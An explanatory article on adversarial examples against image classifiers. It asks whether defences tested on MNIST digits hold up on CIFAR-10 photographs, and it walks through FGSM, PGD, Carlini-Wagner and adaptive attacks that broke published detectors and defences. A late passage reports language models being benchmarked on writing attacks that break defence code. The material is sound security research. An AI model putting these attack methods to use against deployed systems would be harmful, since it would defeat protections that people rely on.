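# Do defences that work on MNIST also work on CIFAR-10?

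## What does it mean to test a defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which are stacks of simple layers. A network's output depends on a large set of stored numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network labels its training pictures correctly. These networks do very well on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can often make one give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A defence is any way of building, training or running a network that aims to make such attacks fail.

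Researchers test a defence by attacking it on a set of pictures. The two sets they have used most are MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. Digits are quick to work with, so researchers first published many defences with results on MNIST, and readers often assumed that the defences would also work on photographs.

### The two datasets

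*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. US Census Bureau employees wrote some of the digits and high-school students wrote the rest, and no writer appears in both the training and the test set. The original scans were black and white, and the grey levels come only from the smoothing of edges when LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels. They then placed the digit's centre of mass at the middle of the image. Every digit therefore has roughly the same size and position, on an empty background.

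Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. There are 6,000 images in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. On MNIST, even a plain linear classifier reaches 88%, and LeCun's convolutional networks of the 1990s passed 99%. On CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky's early baseline reached 82%, or 89% with artificially varied training images. For *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) trained ordinary networks to attack, which reached 99.3% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The best networks have since passed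 99% on CIFAR-10, so by clean accuracy alone the two tasks now look almost equally solved.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have very different pixel values. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) plotted how often each pixel value occurs and found that MNIST values are close to binary, while CIFAR-10 values spread over the whole range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an MNIST pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink".

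Entropy puts a number on this. If p(v) is the share of pixels with value v, the entropy per pixel is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

The entropy per pixel is 8 bits if all 256 values are equally common, and 0.72 bits if 80% of pixels are blank and 20% are solid ink. A low-entropy dataset is one whose images carry little information per pixel, usually because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. MNIST is the standard example. The formula treats each pixel separately, so it overstates the information in CIFAR-10, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other. It still captures the property that matters to a defender, who can remove a small change to a near-binary pixel by rounding.

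### How large is a small change?

The attacker starts from an image x with correct label y and looks for a perturbation δ that makes the network mislabel x + δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measure δ in three ways, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The L0 norm counts the pixels that change. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white has size 1 under all three norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 784 under L0, 2.8 under L2 and 0.1 under L∞.

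The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured under a chosen norm. Most work on defences uses L∞. No norm matches human perception exactly, and real attackers have no reason to stay within a limit set by one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept both objections in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but still defend testing with norms because a network that can't resist small changes under a norm will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, although resisting them doesn't prove that it is safe.

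The simplest example of why such small changes work is a linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow and colleagues let the attacker move each input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sum moves by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, even though the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. For 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and an ε of 0.03, the sum shifts by about 9, although no pixel has visibly changed.

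### Three ways to search for an adversarial example

Goodfellow and colleagues turned that argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training uses a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

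x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the weights. The attack needs a single gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a network of a type called maxout misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The gradient is reliable only close to the starting image, so one long step can miss adversarial examples that several short steps would find. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and repeat

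xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. They also used PGD as a defence, in adversarial training, which attacks each image and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked version correctly. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over every δ within the budget.

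PGD's extra steps matter in testing because FGSM alone would have overstated the robustness of both of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. Their MNIST network classified 95.6% of images correctly under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and ask whether an attack succeeds within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the outcome, a wrong class t that the attacker has picked, and searches for the smallest change that produces it:

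minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), keeping every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1, with

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The Z values are the network's raw class scores, before it converts them into probabilities. The inner difference drops below zero as soon as class t has the highest score, and κ sets how far ahead t must be (Carlini and Wagner normally use κ = 0). The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attack finds a good value by repeated trial. The gradient of a maximum acts only on the single largest change, so the L∞ version instead penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold until the attack no longer succeeds.

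Carlini and Wagner made undefended networks assign the chosen wrong class to every test image in both datasets. For a randomly chosen target class, the mean L∞ change was 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, what he may change and what he knows. He knows the network's structure and weights in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack, where he may still be able to send the network images and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. If a defence makes random choices while it runs, the attacker in such a test knows how it draws its random numbers but not which ones will come next.

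Knowing the weights does not help an attacker who applies a standard attack without considering the defence. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish an attacker who does not know that a defence exists, one who knows its type but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it. A defence should at least withstand the first of these.

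Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The training made the raw class scores about a hundred times larger, which pushed the output probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1 and made the gradients too small for the computer to represent. The earlier attacks failed because they needed those gradients. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack used the raw scores instead and succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It needed a mean L∞ change of 0.18 on MNIST, compared with 0.16 without distillation, and 0.023 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.013.

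In a bit-flip attack, the attacker leaves the picture unchanged and damages the network by flipping single bits of its weights in the computer's memory. The damage depends heavily on which bits the attacker flips. In a weight stored as an 8-bit whole number, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1, and flipping the highest changes it by 128. The attack is limited by the number of bits flipped rather than by ε. Carlini and colleagues mention flipping weight bits as something an unconstrained attacker could do, and place it outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. Testing a network against altered pixels therefore doesn't show whether it resists altered weights, and defences against bit flips, such as answering from a randomly chosen layer, need separate tests.

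### What a robustness score measures

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, because that would mean ruling out every permitted change to every image. An attack gives an upper bound. If the network misclassifies 40 of 100 images under attack, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound. Certified robustness gives a lower bound, using a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction for a given image. If such proofs exist for 35 correctly classified images out of 100, robust accuracy is at least 35%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the certified figure is often much too low, especially for networks that were not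 trained for certification.

An empirical score is therefore only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. RobustBench is a public ranking of defended classifiers, and its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence: two forms of PGD that set their own step sizes, a search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that uses no gradients. Each attack runs on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and colleagues also ask for adaptive attacks, and they exclude some kinds of defence, including randomised ones, because no standard test measures them reliably.

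Other papers report an attack success rate, which is hard to compare with robust accuracy unless the paper says which images it counted. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%. The attack therefore succeeded on about 48% of the images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, but the network was wrong on 54% of all images under attack. Papers that use the Carlini-Wagner attack often report the average size of the smallest successful change instead, and a larger average is better for the defender.

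### Why the two scores are not on one scale

The usual L∞ budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.031, on CIFAR-10. On the 0-to-255 scale used in image files, an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 76 on MNIST and up to 8 on CIFAR-10.

The budgets differ because a perturbation should not change what the picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a large budget on MNIST by its near-binary pixels, since people can still read the digits easily after a change of 0.25. But even on MNIST, as Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. Photographs depend on finer shades, so their budget is smaller.

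| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Customary L∞ budget | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| Mean L∞ change needed against an undefended network, random target class (Carlini and Wagner) | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy of the same network at the customary budget, strongest white-box test | 89.3% | 45.8% |

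The last row probably reflects more than the images themselves. In raw pixel values, the CIFAR-10 attacker has about a tenth of the MNIST attacker's budget and still does far more damage, and a budget as large as MNIST's could only lower the 45.8%. But the budgets are much closer relative to the change that breaks an undefended network. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is about twice that change (0.16), and the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031 is a little over twice the corresponding 0.013. This comparison is rough because it uses only one pair of networks, and the CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of only 80%. It does suggest that the two tests are similarly severe relative to the change that breaks each kind of network, and that comparing the budgets directly in pixel values is misleading.

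The networks differ as well. Mądry and colleagues used two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer for MNIST, and a far deeper network with widened layers for CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to compare defences across datasets. When a defence was claimed to be secure on both MNIST and a larger dataset, they attacked it only on the larger one.

The CIFAR-10 budget is also disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so strongly that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on images this small do not generalise well to higher resolutions. RobustBench has no MNIST ranking. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and ImageNet. For ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, it halves the L∞ budget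 to 4/255.

### What "transfer" can mean

A claim that a defence transfers from MNIST to CIFAR-10 usually means that the same method, used to train a new network on CIFAR-10, gives comparable protection there. Ding and colleagues stress that retraining doesn't guarantee this, because the same training method can produce very different robustness on different data. Since the perturbation budgets differ, "comparable" has to mean a similar gain over an undefended network, measured on each dataset with a test suited to it, rather than an equal score.

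A researcher who uses MNIST to choose between ideas makes a weaker assumption, that a defence that beats another on MNIST's digits should also beat it on CIFAR-10's photographs. The ranking of methods can stay the same even if every method loses half its protection, and it can change even if the average score does not. Ding and colleagues warn that some datasets may not be representative enough for comparing robust training methods.

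Fine-tuning, by contrast, transfers a particular network. Someone trains it on one dataset, keeps some or all of its weights and continues training on the other, hoping its robustness will persist. To move from MNIST to CIFAR-10, the network must first handle three colour channels instead of one grey channel. A method may work when retrained on CIFAR-10 even if the robustness a network learned on MNIST does not survive fine-tuning.

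Adversarial examples also transfer between models, so an image made to fool one network often fools another trained separately for the same task. An attacker without access to the target's internals can therefore train a substitute, attack that, and send the resulting images to the target. Mądry and colleagues found that this kind of attack was weaker on CIFAR-10. Their defended network was 50.0% accurate against seven steps of PGD run on the network itself, and 64.2% accurate against examples from an independently trained copy. A defence that blocks transferred examples has passed a black-box test on one dataset, but this doesn't show whether its method works on another.

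## Which defences held on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10, and was the dataset to blame?

Several defences published in 2016 and 2017 seemed to work on MNIST but did little or nothing on CIFAR-10. A defence may depend on a feature of digit images that photographs lack, such as an empty border. Or it may never have worked at all, and the researchers who published it tested it with attacks too weak to reveal this. A weak attack can make a defence look good on any dataset, but so much early work used only MNIST that people could easily blame the digits for failures that had another cause.

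The dataset explains some of the failures, but testing with weak attacks explains more. Every attack in this section changes the input image, not the network's stored weights.

### Ten detectors on two datasets

A detector tries to recognise an adversarial example as an attack and reject it, rather than classify it correctly. In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, some used statistics of the pixels or hidden layers, and some blurred the image or added randomness. Carlini and Wagner attacked each detector first with their standard attack, which ignores the detector, and then with an adaptive attack. They recorded the share of adversarial examples the detector caught, the share of clean images it wrongly rejected (false alarms), and the mean distortion (the average L2 size of the change the attacker needed). Clean accuracy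 was 99.4% for their MNIST network and 91.5% for their CIFAR-10 network.

Two of the detectors were trained on attacked images. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class to the classifier for adversarial examples. Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell attacked images from clean ones. On MNIST, the eleventh class caught 98.5% of the standard attacks and the separate network caught 98%. Neither team had claimed that its method worked on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner tried this approach there, it detected 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of clean images. If 10 of every 1,000 images were attacks, the detector would flag 7 attacks and 396 clean images.

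The MNIST digits clearly made detection easier, but only against an attacker who ignored the detector. The adaptive attack on the separate network treats the detector's output as one more class score, scaled so that it exceeds all the others exactly when the detector would reject the image. An ordinary attack on the combined scores can then succeed only by fooling both the classifier and the detector. It succeeded on every MNIST image, and the mean distortion rose only from 2.05 without a defence to 2.31. The standard attack on the network retrained with an eleventh class also succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.26. On CIFAR-10 the increase in distortion was below 5%, so neither detector was much of an obstacle on either dataset.

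Metzen and colleagues designed a detector for CIFAR-10 alone, and it too looked stronger than it was when tested on weak attacks. It reads the output of an inner layer of the classifier, and it caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of clean images. An adaptive attack fooled the classifier and detector together at a mean distortion of 0.227, compared with 0.169 to fool the undefended network, and the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

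Other defences failed on both datasets. One looked for unusual statistics in the hidden layers. Its first stage caught 62% of standard attacks on MNIST with 37% false alarms, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% false alarms. Another tested whole batches of images statistically, but could not tell 100 adversarial MNIST digits from 100 clean ones, or 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs from clean ones. Blurring each image before classification undid 80% of the standard attacks on MNIST, but the blur is effectively another layer of the network, and an attacker who includes it in the gradient computation needs no more distortion than without the blur.

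Carlini and Wagner found that, against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets. They described a detector based on random dropout as the only one not completely broken. They also concluded that testing on MNIST alone is not enough, and two of the detectors are especially clear examples of why.

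### The detector that had found an empty border

Hendrycks and Gimpel based their detector on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that describes each image as a weighted sum of pixel patterns called components. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so PCA finds 784 components. The first is the pattern along which the training images differ most, and each later one accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible. The early components capture the broad shapes of the digits, and the last ones capture whatever hardly varies from image to image.

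Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples put unusually large weights on the last components, which suggested a test that rejects any image whose weights there are too large. Carlini and Wagner repeated the measurement by averaging the absolute weight of each component over many images. Clean and adversarial digits had the same average weights on the first components but very different ones on the last. The test caught attacks that were not designed to evade it.

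They then asked why the late weights differed. Because each digit sits in the centre of its frame, the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. Pixels that never vary add nothing to the differences between training images, so they end up in the last PCA components. The last 74 components, 9.4% of the total, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. A standard attack makes small changes across the whole image, including the border, and once a few border pixels rise above zero, the late weights grow from almost nothing to a measurable size.

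The detector was therefore checking whether the margin had been changed. Photographs have no blank margin, and when Carlini and Wagner ran the same analysis on CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the test can avoid it by leaving the margin alone. When Carlini and Wagner changed only the early components, the detector missed the resulting images. The detector seemed to work because of the dataset, and nobody noticed how easy it was to avoid on digits because it hadn't been tested against an attacker who knew about it.

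### Kernel density estimation

Feinman and colleagues compared images by what the network makes of them instead of by their pixels. The last hidden layer turns each image x into a list of numbers, h(x), that summarises its content. If the network assigns x to class t, the detector measures how close h(x) lies to the summaries of the training images of that class, X_t:

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over every s in X_t.

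The score is high when many training images of class t are near the input, and σ controls how near they must be to count. The detector rejects any image whose score is below a threshold, on the theory that an adversarial example is labelled as one class but doesn't resemble the images in that class.

The detector scores how typical an image is of the class it is assigned, and on MNIST adversarial examples from standard attacks scored lower than normal images, as the theory predicted. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial example and found that the adversarial example had the higher score 80% of the time, so no choice of threshold could make the detector reliable.

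In their adaptive attack on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually caught. They then kept adjusting it, adding a penalty whenever its score was lower than that of a typical training image, until the detector accepted it. The mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice something wrong with the digit. Keeping the defender's training data secret did not help, because an attacker with a separate 5% of the data succeeded at the same distortion.

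Kernel density estimation gave partial protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner believe the detector acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training examples closest to it. They cite earlier evidence that a very similar method resists attack on MNIST.

### Three defences that failed on both datasets

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked three defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and broke all three on both datasets. This is some evidence that MNIST was not the main problem, because if it were, defences that failed on CIFAR-10 should usually have held on MNIST.

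MagNet, by Meng and Chen, uses auto-encoders, which are networks trained to compress an image and rebuild it. They rebuild images accurately only when those images resemble their training data. MagNet rejects an input if it differs too much from its rebuilt version. Otherwise, it passes the rebuilt version to the classifier, which should remove any small perturbation. Meng and Chen claimed security only against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the auto-encoders, and they trained several auto-encoders so that the defence could pick one at random. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 of their own and searched for changes that got past all of them at once. The resulting images also got past the defender's auto-encoders, to which the attack had no access.

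The "efficient defense" of Zantedeschi and colleagues adds random noise to the training images and caps the output of each unit in the network at 1. APE-GAN uses a generator, a network that produces images, to repair each input before classification. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack worked against both, and the only change it needed was to include APE-GAN's generator in the computation. Under this attack, the generator moved the adversarial examples further from the original images, from an average distance of 4.3 to 5.8.

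The table gives the mean L2 distortion the attacks needed without and with the defence. The two studies used different undefended networks, so only the percentages are comparable across rows.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh class (Grosse and colleagues) | 2.05 → 2.26 (+10%) | less than +5% |
| Kernel density estimation | 2.05 → 3.81 (+86%) | fails against standard attacks |
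| MagNet | 1.64 → 2.25 (+37%) | 0.30 → 0.45 (+50%) |
| "Efficient defense" | 2.04 → 2.58 (+26%) | 0.56 → 0.67 (+20%) |
| APE-GAN | 2.04 → 2.17 (+6%) | 0.43 → 0.72 (+67%) |

MagNet and APE-GAN raised the distortion an attack needed by a larger percentage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although the altered photographs were still hard to tell from the originals. The attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images against both defences on both datasets, so people had overrated the defences because of weak original tests rather than the choice of MNIST.

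### Defences that hid their gradients

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), most of which had been tested on photographs from the start. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. The network still had adversarial examples close to each image, but the gradient no longer pointed towards them, so attacks that follow the gradient failed to find them.

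They describe three ways this happens. A defence may contain a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of yes-or-no flags, so that with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually flips no flag, so the gradient is zero. A defence may also make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is misleading for the next. Or it may run the image through so many steps that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

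An attacker can get around each of these problems. If a step has no gradient, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation of that step, a technique that Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If the defence is a long chain of computation, the attacker can again use a smooth approximation, or rewrite the problem in terms of variables with usable gradients.

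Thermometer encoding had a reported robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 0.031, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0%. A version combined with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The network had been trained against a weak attack and had learned to withstand only that attack.

Researchers claimed that four of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients worked on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST. They had therefore overrated six of the defences on photographs, not on MNIST's digits. Athalye and colleagues did not test those six on MNIST, so their results don't show how much protection the defences would keep there.

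The MNIST defence, Defense-GAN, also lost the least. It replaces each input with the closest image that a generator trained on digits can produce. This assumes that the generator will not produce adversarial images, but Athalye and colleagues constructed some from its output, at 1.46 times the distortion needed against an undefended network. A version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest image would leave those examples unchanged and misclassify them. The actual program searches only approximately, and its errors happened to spoil the attack. A second attack, designed for the actual program, reduced its robust accuracy to 55%. Its inventors had not shown that Defense-GAN works on CIFAR-10, so this may be another defence that suits digits. But much of its remaining robustness came from the imprecise search, which is a poor basis for security.

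Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the same problem into a formula. Let L be the average loss when the attacker finds the worst permitted change to every image, and L̂ the average loss when he uses some particular attack f. They call the difference

obscurity = L − L̂

and it measures how much danger the attack f has missed. A published robustness score reflects only L̂. A defence can therefore improve its score by lowering L, which makes the network safer, or by raising the obscurity, which does not.

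Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradients. It moves all the pixels by a small amount in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, compares the two losses, and averages many such comparisons to estimate which way to change the image. PixelDefend, which tries to clean each image with a model of what natural images look like, had a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 under the original type of test and less than 10% under this one. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% with an unrelated attack. Both teams thus found that almost all of PixelDefend's apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 came from making adversarial examples harder for the original attacks to find.

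### Logit pairing and a misleading gap between datasets

An inadequate attack can also create a gap between the two datasets that looks like a dataset effect. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits (raw class scores) to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing matches each image with an attacked version of itself, and Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy under white-box attack on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Two other methods take less computation and need no attacked images during training. Clean logit pairing matches ordinary images with each other, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

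In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained all three kinds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD. They first used the usual settings and a single starting point, then searched for better step sizes, took more steps and restarted the attack from many random points. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.063 (twice the customary value) on CIFAR-10.

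| Training method | MNIST, usual PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, usual PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The strongest attack removed clean logit pairing's protection on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the usual PGD attack alone would have suggested that the defence worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, increasing the number of steps to 200 and making them larger still left clean logit pairing with 29.1% accuracy and logit squeezing with 39.0% when the attack ran from a single starting point. Removing most of the remaining accuracy took 10,000 restarts, compared with 100 on CIFAR-10. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they saw many separate peaks, so an attack's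 outcome depended heavily on where it started.

Adversarial training serves as a control because it kept 88.0% accuracy on MNIST under the same strongest attack, so that attack does not break every defence on digits. Adversarial logit pairing also kept some accuracy on both datasets, with 88.9% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10 when Mosbach and colleagues used it without full adversarial training. Its advantage over adversarial training was much smaller than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. The inflated results were not limited to small images. Mosbach and colleagues lowered the accuracy of one of the original team's networks, fine-tuned on a reduced version of ImageNet, from 31.8% to 3.6%.

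### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 almost every paper that proposed a defence included some form of adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, although some kept part of their robustness. They worked mostly on CIFAR-10. The exceptions were a defence they attacked only on MNIST, one for speech recognition, and a generative classifier they attacked on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

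Stronger attacks sharply lowered the measured accuracy of one ensemble defence, though the dataset, network and budget stayed the same. Pang and colleagues trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, so that an image that fooled one would be less likely to fool the others. They reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, measured with ten attack steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts on each image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards it. After several repetitions, accuracy was 0%.

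In another case, Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy for their error-correcting defence at an L∞ budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey, so the attack they used must have been failing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a series of logarithms that the computer could not calculate accurately. After removing the logarithms and strengthening the attack, they cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget from 57% to under 5%.

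Tramèr and colleagues attacked one defence only on MNIST, and it failed there too. This defence, by Bafna and colleagues, compresses each image and then restores it to remove changes to a small number of pixels. Bafna and colleagues had claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who may change 55 pixels, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that changing 25 can be enough to alter which digit a person sees. When they included the compression step in their attack, it succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels. Attacking an undefended network takes about 15, so the defence added no protection.

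Researchers had therefore overrated their defences even when they tested on CIFAR-10. Using photographs removes the advantages specific to digits, but a defence can still look stronger than it is if the attack used to test it is weak.

### Nine defences on photographs and clothing

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, compared nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST under the same attacks. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing, because they expected digits to be too easy to show which defences were good and which were bad. The attacks are black-box attacks, in which the attacker crafts images using a substitute network and then tries them on the defended one. In the stronger version, the attacker trains the substitute on labels that the defended network returns. The paper scores each defence by subtracting an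 undefended network's accuracy on the attack images from the defended network's accuracy.

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points. Buffer Zones, in which several networks vote and reject any image they disagree about, improved it by at least 25 points on both datasets, but lowered clean accuracy by about 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST. Barrage of Random Transforms reached a 25-point improvement only on Fashion-MNIST, and The Odds are Odd did so only on CIFAR-10.

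Barrage of Random Transforms applies a random series of distortions, such as compression, swirling and added noise, before classification. With the maximum number of distortions, it did much better than the undefended network on Fashion-MNIST but usually worse on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the cause is the drop in accuracy on clean images. The distortions lowered clean accuracy by about 21 points on Fashion-MNIST, to 72%, and by more than 40 points on CIFAR-10, to 48%, which left little accuracy to protect. The researchers conclude that designers need to choose the distortions separately for each dataset.

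The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image several times and rejects the image if the class scores shift in a suspicious way. Against attackers who held between 1% and 100% of the training data, it gained an average of 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, so a simpler dataset does not always favour the defender. The gain on CIFAR-10 also depended on the attacker's limited knowledge. In a white-box test on CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues made images whose class scores matched those of ordinary images from another class, and the detection rate fell from the 71.4% its inventors had reported to 0%.

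Mahmood and colleagues kept the attacks and, in most cases, the type of network the same, so these results are better evidence of a dataset effect than two separately published scores. The results are weaker evidence about MNIST in particular, because photographs of clothing contain many more shades of grey than handwritten digits do.

### Automated attacks on published defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested how well language models could do this. They collected 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, gave a model the code and 1,000 images, and asked for adversarial examples within the usual perturbation budgets. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its original value. In March 2025 the best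 system, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51, but much stronger models have appeared since.

The system had to complete four stages for each defence. It ran 31 defences correctly, obtained a gradient from 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and extended that attack to many steps on 11. Most of the failures came before any real attack had begun. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow programming library, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have.

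Carlini and colleagues list their results by defence rather than by dataset, so the results cannot show whether defences tested on digits were easier to break. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of a MagNet implementation from 71% to 0.1%. None of the models produced a working attack on a defence by Pang and colleagues that changes the training loss function, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to below 0.5% on CIFAR-10 by hand. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust, because the code may simply be awkward to attack.

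### How to tell a dataset effect from an attack effect

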